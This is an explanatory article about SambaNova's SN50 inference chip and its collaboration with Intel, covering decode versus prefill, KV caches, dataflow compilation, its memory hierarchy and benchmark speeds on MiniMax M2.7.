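# SambaNova's SN50 Chip and Its Partnership with Intel

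## What was announced and how AI models are served

SambaNova, a chip company in San Jose, California, introduced the SN50 on 24 February 2026. The chip is a processor for inference, which means running a trained AI model to answer requests. On the same day, the company announced a planned multi-year collaboration with Intel and a funding round of more than $350 million.

According to SambaNova (2026), each SN50 has five times the computing power and four times the network bandwidth of its predecessor, and up to 256 of the chips can be linked together. The company said shipments would begin later in the year, and advertised a top speed five times that of competing chips at a third of the cost of GPUs, the graphics processors that do most AI computing. The collaboration with Intel involves expanding SambaNova's cloud service on servers with Intel's Xeon processors, combining SambaNova's systems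 with Intel's processors and networking equipment, and selling the combined systems through Intel's sales channels. Intel also "plans to make a strategic investment", but the announcement did not state the amount or give any volumes for the collaboration. SambaNova planned to spend the money from the funding round on SN50 production, more cloud capacity and software work.

Rodrigo Liang, who had run processor development at Oracle, founded SambaNova in 2017 with the Stanford professors Kunle Olukotun and Chris Ré, and became its chief executive. When the company first made its plans public, it said its technology came from the two professors' research, which the US defence research agency DARPA had funded (SambaNova, 2018). It also named as chairman Lip-Bu Tan, an investor who is now Intel's chief executive. Its first commercial system, the DataScale SN10-8R, was released in December 2020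 and fitted eight chips and 12 terabytes of memory into a quarter of a rack. SambaNova promised at launch that the system would handle both training and inference (insideHPC, *SambaNova Systems Announces SambaNova DataScale*, 2020). Cutress (2020), in *SambaNova Breaks Cover*, described it as aimed mainly at training, because that was how early customers used it. Those customers included the Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos national laboratories.

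By April 2025 SambaNova had laid off 15% of its staff and turned from training to selling inference as a cloud service, according to xpu.pub's *SambaNova Retreats from Training, Bets on Inference Services* (2025), which cited EE Times. The change made practical sense because customers who rent a running model do not have to buy hardware from an unfamiliar vendor or adapt software to it, and a company that backs away from training can drop much of the software that training needs. xpu.pub also doubted the chips' effectiveness because SambaNova had never published results on MLPerf, the industry's standard benchmark.

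Intel had had little success with AI accelerators. In October 2024 its then chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, told investors that the company would miss its target of $500 million in yearly revenue from its Gaudi chips, according to CRN's *Intel Cancels Falcon Shores AI Chip To Focus On 'Rack-Scale Solution'*. Three months later Intel decided to keep Falcon Shores, the planned successor to Gaudi 3, as an internal test chip, Fortune (2025) reported. In its *Form 10-K* for 2025, the annual report it files with US regulators, Intel called the Gaudi effort unsuccessful and recorded inventory-related charges of $922 million in 2024 and $375 million in 2025. Intel was also losing sales of its main product, general-purpose processors (CPUs), because data-centre customers were often buying GPU systems instead. In the same filing, Intel said it planned to partner with companies working on inference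 and AI agents, and to make its CPUs their platform of choice. SambaNova, whose cloud runs on Xeon servers, fits that plan. Intel still plans to make its own accelerators as well, and promised in the filing to release a new inference GPU roughly every year. SambaNova gains Intel's global reach, according to SiliconANGLE's *SambaNova steps up its challenge to Nvidia with new chip* (2026). The article also cited a December 2025 Bloomberg report that Intel was considering an offer of about $1.6 billion for all of SambaNova.

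### One request, step by step

SambaNova's case for the SN50 depends on how language models produce text. A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often part of a word. The model consists of weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. In the simplest design, the chip does one multiplication and one addition with each weight for every token.

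The first phase of processing a prompt is prefill. All the prompt's tokens are already available, so the chip can process them in parallel. For each token, every layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. The server stores these lists in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again.

In the next phase, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chip reads the weights and the whole KV cache, then adds the new token's keys and values to the cache. It cannot start on the tenth token until the ninth exists, because the ninth is part of the input. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) call prefill "inherently parallel" and decode "inherently sequential".

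The KV cache grows with the conversation. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give its size for one user as

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2 bytes,

where the first 2 stands for keys and values and the last for the two bytes that each number occupies. For Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes, the cache comes to 1.3 gigabytes at about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes at 128,000. Four users with conversations of the longer kind would need more memory for their caches than for the model.

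### Why decode leaves the arithmetic units idle

A hypothetical chip can read 10 terabytes per second from its memory and perform 2,000 trillion operations per second. It runs a model with 100 billion one-byte weights, which take up 100 gigabytes. Each token requires 200 billion operations.

In prefill, the chip reads the weights once, which takes 10 milliseconds, and uses them for every token of the prompt. For a 1,000-token prompt, the arithmetic takes 100 milliseconds, so the arithmetic determines how long prefill takes, and the arithmetic units are busy the whole time.

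In decode, the chip reads the same 100 gigabytes to produce each token. The reading still takes 10 milliseconds, but the arithmetic takes only 0.1 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are therefore idle 99% of the time, and the user receives at most 100 tokens per second. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 10 seconds, a hundred times as long as processing a prompt of the same length. Doubling the chip's memory bandwidth would halve the wait, but doubling its arithmetic speed would not shorten it.

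Engineers express this as a ratio, the number of operations a task performs for each byte it reads. The imaginary chip can perform 200 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so memory speed limits any task with a ratio below 200. Prefill of the 1,000-token prompt performs 2,000 operations per byte, and decode for one user performs 2. Patel and Singh find that the part of decode that reads the KV cache is far below the threshold on essentially all current accelerators. Chip development has made the mismatch worse. Ma and Patterson note that between 2012 and 2022 the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs (at 64-bit precision) grew 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth grew only 17-fold.

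### Speed for one user against output for all

There is a way to put the idle units to work. Once the chip has read a weight, it can apply it to many users' tokens before fetching the next one. This is batching. The weights then cost 10 milliseconds per step however many users share them. The KV caches do not benefit, since each belongs to one conversation. If every user on the imaginary chip has a cache of 2 gigabytes, each adds 0.2 milliseconds of reading to every step:

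| Users at once | Time per step | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second for all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2 ms | 98 | 98 |
| 50 | 20 ms | 50 | 2,500 |
| 200 | 50 ms | 20 | 4,000 |

The third column is interactivity, the tokens per second that one user receives. The last is throughput per chip, the tokens per second that one chip produces for all users. Going from one user to 50 halves interactivity but multiplies throughput by about 25, an excellent tradeoff for whoever pays for the chip. Going from 50 to 200 is a much worse tradeoff, because the chip then spends 40 of every 50 milliseconds reading caches.

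Throughput largely determines what a token costs to produce, and interactivity determines how fast the service feels. In *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?*, Shan, Nishball and Quilici (2026) show a GPU configuration in which raising interactivity from roughly 25 to 260 tokens per second cuts throughput from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second per GPU. Output falls about thirtyfold for a tenfold gain in speed. A chip's speed and cost per token therefore vary with the setting, and either figure means little without the other measured at the same one.

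The toy example simplifies a few things. Decode can also be limited by arithmetic capacity when batches are large enough, and prefill can be limited by memory bandwidth when the prompt is very short (64 tokens, say) or very long, according to the analysis in *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for separate prefill and decode chips. Bandwidth also sets only an upper limit on speed. Shan and colleagues calculate that a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, running the open-weight model GLM-5 for a single user, has the bandwidth for up to 3,047 tokens per second. In practice GPUs fall far short of that. They run a model as a long series of small programs, called kernels, and at this speed they would spend more time starting and synchronizing the kernels than reading memory.

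### Why agents make decode speed matter more

At 50 tokens per second, a chatbot already produces text faster than a person reads. SambaNova is selling the SN50 for a different use, AI agents. An agent is a program in which a model works towards a goal over many steps and uses tools, such as a web search or a code editor. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) contrasts a chatbot request, which a server can treat as one self-contained call, with a request to an agent, which is a long run of model calls, tool calls and updates.

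Each call has to wait for the result of the one before, so the delays add up. Suppose an agent makes 40 calls and generates 500 tokens in each. Generating them takes 400 seconds at 50 tokens per second and 100 seconds at 200 tokens per second. If the tools need another 100 seconds, the whole task takes 200 seconds on the faster chip instead of 500. A chip that generates tokens four times as fast therefore completes the task 2.5 times as fast, and the user gets the result five minutes sooner.

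Measurements of real agents support this, with some conditions. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code with two open-weight models on five sets of tasks. Most combinations of model and task set averaged between 12 and 62 turns, or rounds of tool use, per task. Tools took up to 28.7% of the time, with the highest share on general-assistant tasks that involved a lot of web searching. A faster AI chip will not shorten the time spent on tools.

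Decode took 91.0% to 98.6% of the model's time, even though the agent sends its whole history back to the model at every turn. On the software engineering tasks, that history averaged 69,000 to 80,000 tokens. Most of it was unchanged since the previous turn, so the server already had its keys and values in the KV cache, and 84.6% to 99.5% of input tokens needed no new prefill. This result holds only while the cache survives. The caches of many agents with long histories can together exceed a GPU's memory, and Yuan and colleagues warn that a server that discards a cache must repeat the prefill. One of the paper's four authors works at Intel.

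SambaNova's own figure is in the same range. *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the company's account of a talk at the Hot Chips conference, puts decode at 75% to 97% of model-inference time across six configurations of large models. The 97% comes from DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, running on Nvidia's B300 GPU with 4-bit numbers, 8,000 input tokens, 1,000 output tokens and one active request.

That result depends heavily on the chip handling only one request. On the imaginary chip, a request of this size needs 0.8 seconds for prefill and about 10 for decode, so decode takes about 93% of the time. With 50 such requests at once, prefill takes 40 seconds, but batching lets the chip write all 50 answers in 20, so decode's share falls to a third. SambaNova notes that the split varies with the number of simultaneous requests, the model, the context and the precision. Shares above 90% are plausible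 for a fast service with few users per chip, or for agents whose histories stay in the cache. But a GPU's arithmetic speed still matters a great deal on a busy server that receives long, new prompts all day.

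## How the SN50 runs a model

The SN50 runs models using a method called dataflow. Before any request arrives, a compiler (the software that translates a model for the chip) lays out the model's operations across the chip. Each result then passes straight to the units that need it next. SambaNova designed the chip this way to avoid the delays that arise when a model runs as a long series of kernels. On a GPU, each kernel carries out one operation or several combined ones. It reads its input from memory, does its arithmetic and often writes the result back to memory for the next kernel to fetch.

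### What kernels cost on a GPU

In *Kernel Looping*, Koeplinger, Sheeley and other SambaNova employees (2024) measured the overhead of kernels on Nvidia's DGX H100, a server with eight GPUs. They ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model with 8 billion weights, for a single user. The model has 32 layers with the same structure. Each layer took ten kernels, and the steps before and after them took three more in total, so the server launched 323 kernels per token.

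Kernels add time partly because they require extra trips to memory and partly because each one ends with a wait. When eight GPUs share a layer, none can start the next kernel until all have finished the current one. The memory is mostly idle while the slowest units finish and the next kernel starts up.

In decode, the waiting is the bigger problem. For one token, each layer of this model passes the next a list of 4,096 numbers, which takes up 8 kilobytes. Writing that list to memory and reading it back adds little traffic, because the weights of each layer take up more than 400 megabytes. The server reads about 15.4 gigabytes per token, which takes 0.64 milliseconds at its full memory bandwidth of 24 terabytes per second. At that rate it would produce about 1,560 tokens per second, but it actually produced a little over 300. That works out at roughly 10 microseconds per kernel, of which reading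 memory needs only 2. Koeplinger and colleagues put the server at 21% of its bandwidth limit.

This is hard for GPUs because splitting a small model across eight of them leaves each kernel very little work. With larger models, each kernel spends longer reading weights, so the waits matter less.

In prefill, the trips to memory matter more, because the chip handles a list of numbers for every token of the prompt. With 10,000 tokens, each 8-kilobyte result becomes 80 megabytes. The trips also use a lot of electricity. Patel and Singh cite figures showing that, with an older manufacturing process, fetching 64 bits from off-chip memory takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, while an arithmetic operation takes a few.

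### A grid of compute and memory units

The SN50 consists mostly of a grid of small units of four kinds:

| Unit | Full name | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| PCU | Pattern compute unit | Multiplies matrices and does other arithmetic |
| PMU | Pattern memory unit | Holds weights and intermediate results in SRAM, the fast memory on the chip |
| Switch | | Passes data between units |
| AGCU | Address generation and coalescing unit | Moves data between the grid and off-chip memory or other chips |

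*SnapStream* (Li, Farahini and colleagues, 2025) reports that the previous chip, the SN40L, has 1,040 PCUs and 1,040 PMUs. A PCU contains several parallel pipelines, each applying the same operation to many numbers at once. XPU.pub's *New Funding and Chip Whisk SambaNova to its Next Stage* compares the design to an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire after manufacture. An FPGA's building blocks have about 30 logic gates each. SambaNova's blocks are much larger, so the compiler has far fewer to arrange, but it can only build designs that suit them.

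The compiler starts from a graph of the model's operations and the data that passes between them. For each operation, it picks PCUs to do the arithmetic and PMUs to hold the data, then sets the switches so that the result reaches the next operation. It also plans what the AGCUs will fetch. ServeTheHome's *SambaNova’s SN50 RDU for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) explains that once the chip loads this configuration, each unit does its task whenever input arrives and sends the result onwards. A GPU, by contrast, keeps fetching instructions for its units.

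The SN50 also has no hardware-managed caches. A GPU's caches automatically keep copies of recently used data. That takes no planning, but a long stream of weights can push out data that the program was about to reuse. On the SN50, software determines what each PMU holds and when new data replaces it. This avoids unplanned replacement, but the chip has no automatic fallback if the compiler makes a poor plan.

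### One layer, step by step

The SN50 datasheet from SambaNova (2026) shows a transformer layer, the repeating block of a language model, laid out over the grid. In decode, a layer of a model like Llama 3.1 8B works as follows:

1. **Normalization.** The token arrives as a list of numbers. PCUs divide each number by the root mean square of the whole list, which keeps the values in a workable range, and multiply it by a learned weight.
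2. **Queries, keys and values.** The next PCUs multiply the list by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. AGCUs bring the matrices in from off-chip memory piece by piece, and nearby PMUs hold the pieces. The new key and value go into the KV cache.
3. **Attention.** PCUs compare the query with the keys of all the tokens so far and turn the scores into shares that add up to 1. They then use the shares to take a weighted average of the values. In symbols, the result is softmax(qKᵀ/√d)V, where q is the query, K and V are the stored keys and values, and d is the length of the query. The model does this several times in parallel, in what engineers call attention heads.
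4. **Projection.** Another weight matrix combines the results of the heads, and PCUs add the layer's original input.
5. **Feed-forward network.** After a second normalization, PCUs multiply the list by larger matrices that expand it, apply a simple nonlinear function and shrink the list again. These matrices usually hold most of a model's weights, so this step involves a lot of reading. PCUs add the input of this step to the result, which then goes to the next layer.

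The SN40L runs all five steps as a single kernel, where the H100 server needed ten. Engineers call this operator fusion. GPU software does it too, such as the widely used program FlashAttention, which joins all the steps of attention. Koeplinger and colleagues argue that GPUs cannot take fusion as far because they have too little on-chip memory and their internal connections are too rigid.

SambaNova's *Dataflow Architecture™* describes the result as an assembly line. The compiler cuts large matrices into tiles. When a group of units finishes one tile, it passes the result on and starts the next, so many operations run at once. Some steps still have to wait for earlier ones to finish. Normalization, for example, can't calculate the root mean square until it has the whole list. But the AGCUs can keep fetching weights in the meantime, which matters because decode speed depends mainly on keeping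 the memory busy.

PMUs help with this through double buffering. A PMU sets aside two buffers, and while the PCUs work on the tile in one, the next tile loads into the other. If a tile takes 10 microseconds to load and 6 to process, each tile takes 16 microseconds with one buffer but only 10 with two, because the PCUs process it while the next one loads. The PMUs need to hold only a few tiles at a time, so the amount of SRAM in use does not depend on the size of the model, as ServeTheHome notes.

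### From fused layers to a fused model

In 2024, SambaNova's engineers ran various models on eight SN40L chips, with and without fusion. The fused versions ran 2 to 13 times as fast. The experiment measured how much fusion helps an SN40L, not how the chip compares with a GPU. Fusion would probably help a GPU less, because starting a new kernel takes more work on the SN40L, which has to load a new configuration into all its units instead of fetching an ordinary instruction.

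*DFModel* (2024), a tool for predicting the performance of large AI systems, gives a figure in the same range. In its model of a layer of OpenAI's GPT-3 on an eight-chip system, SambaNova's own plan, which divided the layer into four parts, was 4.05 times as fast as one that ran the operations kernel by kernel. The predicted speed of SambaNova's plan was within 3% of the measured speed, but the kernel-by-kernel plan was only modelled.

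Even with each layer fused into a single kernel, the SN40L needed 35 kernel calls per token for Llama 3.1 8B, one for each of the 32 layers and three for the other steps. Koeplinger and colleagues found that the waits between calls took up more than 30% of the time. Because every layer has the same structure, the compiler could replace the 32 calls with one kernel that repeats the layer 32 times. The configuration stays in place, and only the weights and the KV cache change between rounds. This reduced the total to four calls per token and cut the waiting time almost eightfold. Eight SN40L chips then reached 78% of their bandwidth limit.

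The team tried this change, which it named kernel looping, on six models. On 16 chips, it made decode 1.6 times as fast on average, and up to 2.2 times. Before the change, some of the smaller models ran more slowly on 16 chips than on eight, because the waits at the end of each layer outweighed the extra bandwidth. *Dataflow Is All You Need*, a later SambaNova paper by Gandhi, Nandkar and colleagues, reports that combining kernel looping with two other techniques achieved more than 75% of the theoretical peak on a wide range of open models. This evidence is broader than a result from one small model, though it also comes from the company and concerns the SN40L.

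The SN50 uses the same kinds of units and the same approach as the SN40L. In its account of the Hot Chips talk, SambaNova lists operator fusion, double buffering and "persistent decoder execution", which keeps the model running from one token to the next without stopping at kernel boundaries. Kernel looping is an earlier form of the same idea. The SN40L's speedups do not carry over directly, because they depend on the balance between arithmetic, memory and network speed, which SambaNova changed considerably in the new chip.

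### Where "five times more compute" comes from

Of the fivefold gain in computing power that SambaNova (2026) advertised at the launch, a factor of two comes from a smaller number format. The company's product page, SambaNova's *Reconfigurable Dataflow Unit (RDU) Chip*, gives these peak speeds in TFLOPS, or trillions of operations per second:

| Number format | SN40L | SN50 | Gain over the SN40L at BF16 |
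|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 (16 bits) | 640 | 1,600 | 2.5 times |
| FP8 (8 bits) | Not supported | 3,200 | 5 times |

At equal precision, the SN50's peak speed is 2.5 times that of the SN40L. The SN50 can also calculate with 8-bit numbers, which the SN40L could not, and it processes these twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. Customers whose models already use 8-bit numbers therefore get a fivefold gain in peak speed, while those who need 16 bits for accuracy get the 2.5-fold gain.

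The SN50 can also store numbers in FP4, a 4-bit format, but it processes them in the same circuits as FP8. XPU.pub points out that FP4 therefore saves memory without speeding up arithmetic. FP4 could still make decode faster, because the chip would read fewer bytes for each token.

These are peak speeds, which real programs rarely reach. SambaNova measured at least 70% of the peak on matrix multiplications that it split over 8, 16 and 32 SN50 chips. Matrix multiplication is the easiest kind of work for such a chip, and SambaNova says the result does not represent the speed of a whole model. The extra computing power does little to speed up decode with few users, because the SN50's memory bandwidth is about the same as the SN40L's. It helps more with large batches and prefill.

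SambaNova achieved the gain on the same TSMC 5-nanometre process that the SN40L uses, according to the datasheet. In February, The Next Platform's *SambaNova Pits Its Engineering Against Nvidia For Agentic AI* had guessed 3 nanometres, because twice as many units at a 25% higher clock speed would give exactly 2.5 times the performance, and fitting them in would take smaller transistors. The estimate of twice as many units is also doubtful, because the process is unchanged and, according to ServeTheHome, each of the SN50's two pieces of silicon is already as large as a lithography machine can print. The gain may come from more arithmetic in each unit, a higher clock speed or the space SambaNova saved by reducing the SRAM.

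Staying at 5 nanometres spared SambaNova the higher development cost of a 3-nanometre chip, as XPU.pub notes, but competitors are moving to newer manufacturing processes. Amazon's Trainium3, which began shipping in December 2025, is a 3-nanometre chip.

### The price of planning in advance

A compiler can lay out a model in advance only if it knows how much data will pass through each unit. But one user may send 200 tokens and another 100,000, and nobody knows beforehand how long the answers will be.

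The SN40L's compiler deals with this mainly by planning for a fixed maximum length and padding shorter inputs, according to Li and colleagues, most of whom work at SambaNova. The chip then reserves space in the KV cache for the maximum length, even if a conversation is short. In their tests with DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese open-weight model, 16 SN40L chips could serve 64 requests at once with a limit of 32,000 tokens, but only 16 with a limit of 128,000. Raising the limit to accept occasional long requests therefore reduces how many requests the chips can serve at once, even when most are short.

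Fixed sizes also make it harder to adopt new software techniques. Many methods for shrinking the KV cache drop less important tokens as the conversation grows, so the cache changes size while the model runs. Li and colleagues redesigned two such methods to use a constant-size cache, in which new tokens overwrite the oldest of the recent ones. Decode changed little, because the kernel only had to write to a different position. Prefill needed two additional kernels, which added 2% to 5% to its time.

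With a cache of 32,000 tokens for conversations of up to 128,000, the system could serve four times as many requests, and its throughput rose by a factor of up to 4.3. Li and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as minimal, which understates it for long documents. DeepSeek-R1's score on LongBench-v2, a test of understanding long texts, fell from 57.3% to 48.7%. The work shows that engineers can fit a method with changing sizes into a fixed plan if they redesign the method first.

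In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. A part of the model called the router picks them while the model is running, so the compiler cannot determine in advance which experts a token will need. To handle this for DeepSeek-R1, SambaNova put the whole feed-forward step, including all the experts, into one kernel. The layout of the units stays the same, and the router's choice determines which weights they receive. In prefill, the chip loads the next expert's weights while it works on the current one. In decode, it groups the tokens that need the same expert, so it reads each expert's weights only once. Each layer then takes two kernels in decode, one for attention and one for the experts. On the SN50, the experts can also sit on different chips, so the network between them has to carry traffic that changes with every batch.

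Research involving SambaNova's co-founder Kunle Olukotun suggests that these solutions have limits. According to *Streaming Tensor Programs* (Hsu and Olukotun, 2025), existing ways of programming dataflow chips force developers to handle changing sizes and routing with fixed plans or without optimization. The paper proposes a method that lets a program adjust its tile size and the number of units working in parallel to the data it receives. *Elasticy* (2026) builds on that method with a chip design in which the hardware assigns work to physical units while the program runs and buffers can grow as needed. Both are research proposals, and neither describes a feature of the SN50.

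For day-to-day serving, SambaNova uses vLLM, an open-source program that many companies use to run language models. vLLM decides which incoming requests to process together. When one answer is finished, vLLM can give its place to another request instead of waiting for the whole batch to end. This suits a fixed plan because the number of places can stay the same while the requests in them change. SambaNova built and measured its July 2026 demonstration of the SN50 on vLLM, using the Chinese model MiniMax M2.7, according to the company's *SN50 Runs the Fastest MiniMax Speeds in the World* (2026). The company says developers can keep using familiar programming interfaces.

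vLLM makes it easier to use a model that already runs on the SN50. It does not remove the work of getting a new one to run. If a new model uses a different kind of attention, someone has to change the fused kernels, and Li and colleagues left that work for later in the case of two recent designs, one of them DeepSeek Sparse Attention. Customers of SambaNova's cloud can leave this to the company, but they have to wait until it is done. Buyers who want to run their own unusual models on their own racks depend much more on the compiler.

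There is little independent evidence on how well the compiler works. *DABench-LLM* (2026) calls the practicality of dataflow chips for language models "underexplored", introduces a standard way to test them, and reports tests on SambaNova, Cerebras and Graphcore hardware at Argonne National Laboratory. *The xPU-athalon* (2026), a comparison of AI accelerators, concludes that specialized chips will reach their potential only with better compilers and kernels. It also suggests that language models could write those kernels in a fraction of the time human engineers take. Olukotun is working on a similar idea, and discussed using AI agents to build compilers for new hardware in TWIML's *Dataflow Computing for AI Inference with Kunle Olukotun*. If that works, SambaNova could support new models much sooner, and its small software team would be less of a disadvantage against Nvidia. But Nvidia can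 also use AI to write kernels, including fused ones that reduce waiting on its own chips.

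## The three levels of memory and the limit on speed

For every token it writes, the SN50 has to read the model's weights and the KV cache again. How long that takes depends on where the compiler has put them. The chip has three kinds of memory:

| Level | Size per chip | Location | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM | 432 MB | On the chip, divided among the PMUs | Data in use at this moment |
| HBM2E | 64 GB | Beside the chip, in the same package | Weights of the running model, KV caches of active conversations |
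| DDR5 | Up to 2 TB | On the accelerator card | Other models, stored prompts, KV caches of idle conversations |

During decode, the chip streams tiles of weights from HBM into SRAM and writes new keys and values from SRAM to HBM. It doesn't use the DDR5 while the same model and conversations are active. It copies data from the DDR5 when a request needs another model or an earlier prompt, so the DDR5's lower speed adds a delay once per request instead of once per token.

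The SRAM is too small to hold a large model. The 16 chips in a SambaRack SN50, SambaNova's air-cooled rack, have 6.9 gigabytes of SRAM in total. XPU.pub notes that some competing chips can use only on-chip memory. That makes them fast, but a large model then needs a great many chips.

SambaNova's own pages give different DDR5 capacities for the SN50. The datasheet lists up to 2 terabytes per chip, while the product page lists up to 512 gigabytes for both the SN50 and the SN40L. But SambaNova has sold an SN40L rack with 768 gigabytes per chip, according to its specifications, so 512 gigabytes cannot be a hardware limit for that chip. The Next Platform reports that SN50 buyers can choose anything from 256 gigabytes to 2 terabytes. Two terabytes is probably the SN50's true maximum, and 512 gigabytes a configuration that SambaNova currently offers.

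Neither page gives the bandwidth of the HBM. The Next Platform puts it at 1.84 terabytes per second, and Jon Peddie Research's *SambaNova could cap AI capex* at about 1.8. A rough check using figures that ServeTheHome reported from the Hot Chips talk suggests that 1.84 is about right. A system of 512 chips would read more than 350 terabytes per second of useful data while using about 40% of its bandwidth, which implies at least 1.7 terabytes per second per chip.

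At that rate, a chip needs 35 milliseconds to read all 64 gigabytes of its HBM. If it had to read all of it for every token, it could produce no more than 29 tokens per second. To reach 800 tokens per second, it can read at most 2.3 gigabytes per token. Generating tokens this fast for one user therefore requires splitting the reading among many chips.

### Reusing prompts and switching models

The large DDR5 memory suits agents, because most of what they send at each turn is text that the model has already processed. With prompt caching, the server loads the stored keys and values for that text and runs prefill only on the rest. The repeated text must start at the prompt's first token, because each token's keys and values depend on all the tokens before it. If a developer puts the current time at the top of a prompt, the server can't use the cache for anything after it.

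SambaNova introduced prompt caching on its cloud service in July 2026, starting with MiniMax M2.7. According to SambaNova's *Introducing Prompt Caching on SambaCloud* (2026), it cut the wait for the first token from 40.6 seconds to 3.7 for a context of 192,000 tokens, and by a third for one of 8,000. These times were probably measured on SN40L chips, which SambaNova's customers were using for this model that month. Cached tokens cost $0.06 per million instead of $0.60. The shared beginning must be at least 4,096 tokens long, and the service deletes stored prompts when traffic requires it. According to SambaNova's developer documentation, *Prompt caching*, hit rates under sustained traffic typically reach 90% or more after a prompt has come up a few times.

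The extra memory is useful because the caches are large. According to *MiniMax M2.5 / M2.7*, a page by SemiAnalysis, the chip research firm that runs the InferenceX benchmark, the model has 62 layers, each with eight key-value heads of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, the cache takes up about 0.25 megabytes per token, or 49 gigabytes for a prompt of 192,000 tokens. A SambaRack SN50 has 1,024 gigabytes of HBM, of which the model's weights take up 229. The rest has room for the caches of only 16 such prompts. With 512 gigabytes of DDR5 per chip, the rack could store about 170 more, and with 2 terabytes per chip, more than 650.

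DDR5 can also hold models that are not running. An agent might use a large model to plan its work and a smaller one to summarize documents, and the chip can copy each into HBM when the agent needs it. The Next Platform reports that SambaNova uses the term "agentic caching" for both storing context and swapping models.

SambaNova's engineers tested model switching on the SN40L in 2024. They built a service from 150 models with a trillion weights in total, and called each model an expert. Unlike the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, these were complete language models, and the system chose one for each request. At two bytes per weight, the 150 models take up about 2 terabytes, which is too much for the HBM of eight SN40L chips or eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. The system therefore had to keep most experts in slower memory until it chose them for a request.

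Eight SN40L chips copied an expert into HBM 15 times as fast as Nvidia's DGX H100 server and 31 times as fast as the older DGX A100. The GPU servers kept waiting experts in the main processor's memory and had to copy them over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and an accelerator card. On the H100, this link carries about 64 gigabytes per second, so copying 15 times as fast means moving roughly 1 terabyte per second. At that rate, an average expert, at 13 gigabytes, would arrive in about 13 milliseconds instead of 200. The service as a whole ran 3.7 times as fast as on the H100 server, a smaller gain because copying was only part of the work.

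This advantage depends on how many models a customer uses, because GPUs don't have to copy anything if all the models fit in their HBM. Nvidia's newer Grace Blackwell systems also have a much faster link between processor and GPU, which narrows the gap. The SN50's datasheet gives no DDR5 bandwidth, so the 2024 result is evidence for the design and not a measurement of the new chip.

More memory also does not guarantee that a large model runs quickly. At the launch, SambaNova advertised support for models with more than 10 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, a single rack with 2 terabytes of DDR5 per chip could hold a 10-trillion-weight model. But keeping all the weights in HBM, which the chips can read fast enough for decode, would take at least 157 chips.

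### From bandwidth to tokens per second

No chip uses all its memory bandwidth for useful work. Model bandwidth utilization (MBU) is the share of peak bandwidth that moves weights and KV cache during decode. Agarwal, Qureshi and colleagues, in *LLM Inference Performance Engineering*, introduced the measure when they worked at MosaicML, a company that belongs to Databricks. Time that the memory spends idle lowers MBU, and so do trips to store and fetch intermediate results. For one user, it determines speed as follows:

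tokens per second = chips × bandwidth per chip × MBU ÷ bytes read per token

A rack of 16 SN50s has a total memory bandwidth of 29.4 terabytes per second. If a model has to read 10 gigabytes per token and the rack reaches an MBU of 50%, the user receives 1,470 tokens per second. At 100%, the user would receive 2,940, the most that the memory allows when the chips generate one token at a time.

MBU is useful for judging how well one system uses its memory, but it can mislead when comparing systems with different memory speeds. Suppose a chip spends 20 microseconds reading each layer and 5 waiting for other chips, which gives it an MBU of 80%. A chip with memory four times as fast reads the layer in 5 microseconds and also waits for 5. Its MBU is 50%, although it finishes the layer in 10 microseconds instead of 25. Because the SN50 has slow memory, it can reach a high MBU more easily than a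 new GPU can.

The SN50 can compute far faster than its memory can supply data. At its peak speed with 8-bit numbers, it can perform about 1,740 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Decode for one user needs only two operations per byte, so even with perfect use of the memory, more than 99.8% of the arithmetic capacity would be idle. This is surprising for a chip that SambaNova designed for decode. Nvidia's B200 can perform only about 560 such operations per byte read, based on its peak of about 4,500 trillion operations per second and its bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second.

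SambaNova can use the spare capacity for larger batches or for speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the large model accepts three tokens per pass on average, it reads its weights a third as often. The text stays equivalent to what the large model would have produced alone, because the large model rejects tokens that do not fit its own predictions.

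### MiniMax M2.7 at 800 tokens per second

The best public evidence for the SN50's actual MBU comes from running MiniMax M2.7. SambaNova's *SemiAnalysis Benchmarks SambaRack SN50 with Fast Inference on MiniMax M2.7* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis measured about 800 tokens per second for one user on one rack, with each layer split across all 16 chips. The MBU can be calculated from this speed and the model's published dimensions, but the result is not SambaNova's own figure.

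MiniMax M2.7 is a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion weights, of which it uses about 9.8 billion for each token. It stores most of them as 8-bit numbers, so they take up 9.8 gigabytes. The output layer, which turns the model's final result into a choice among 200,064 possible tokens, uses 16-bit numbers. It adds about 1.2 gigabytes, because the layer sizes show that the 9.8 billion does not include it. At 800 tokens per second, the chips therefore read

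11 GB × 800 = 8.8 TB per second.

This is 30% of the rack's 29.4 terabytes per second. A short conversation's KV cache would raise the figure slightly. SambaNova says the same number of SN50s reached 763 tokens per second in an earlier test with 10,000 input tokens. The cache for those tokens adds 2.5 gigabytes, which brings the MBU to about 35%.

These values are well below the 78% that SambaNova's engineers reached in 2024 with a small Llama model on eight SN40Ls, and below the 44% to 51% that the company projects for larger SN50 systems running DeepSeek-R1. Part of the reason is that the chips read little data for each layer of MiniMax M2.7. At 800 tokens per second, each of the model's 62 layers takes about 20 microseconds, but reading the weights takes only 6 of those. The other 14 probably go mostly to exchanging results between the chips and to steps that wait for those results.

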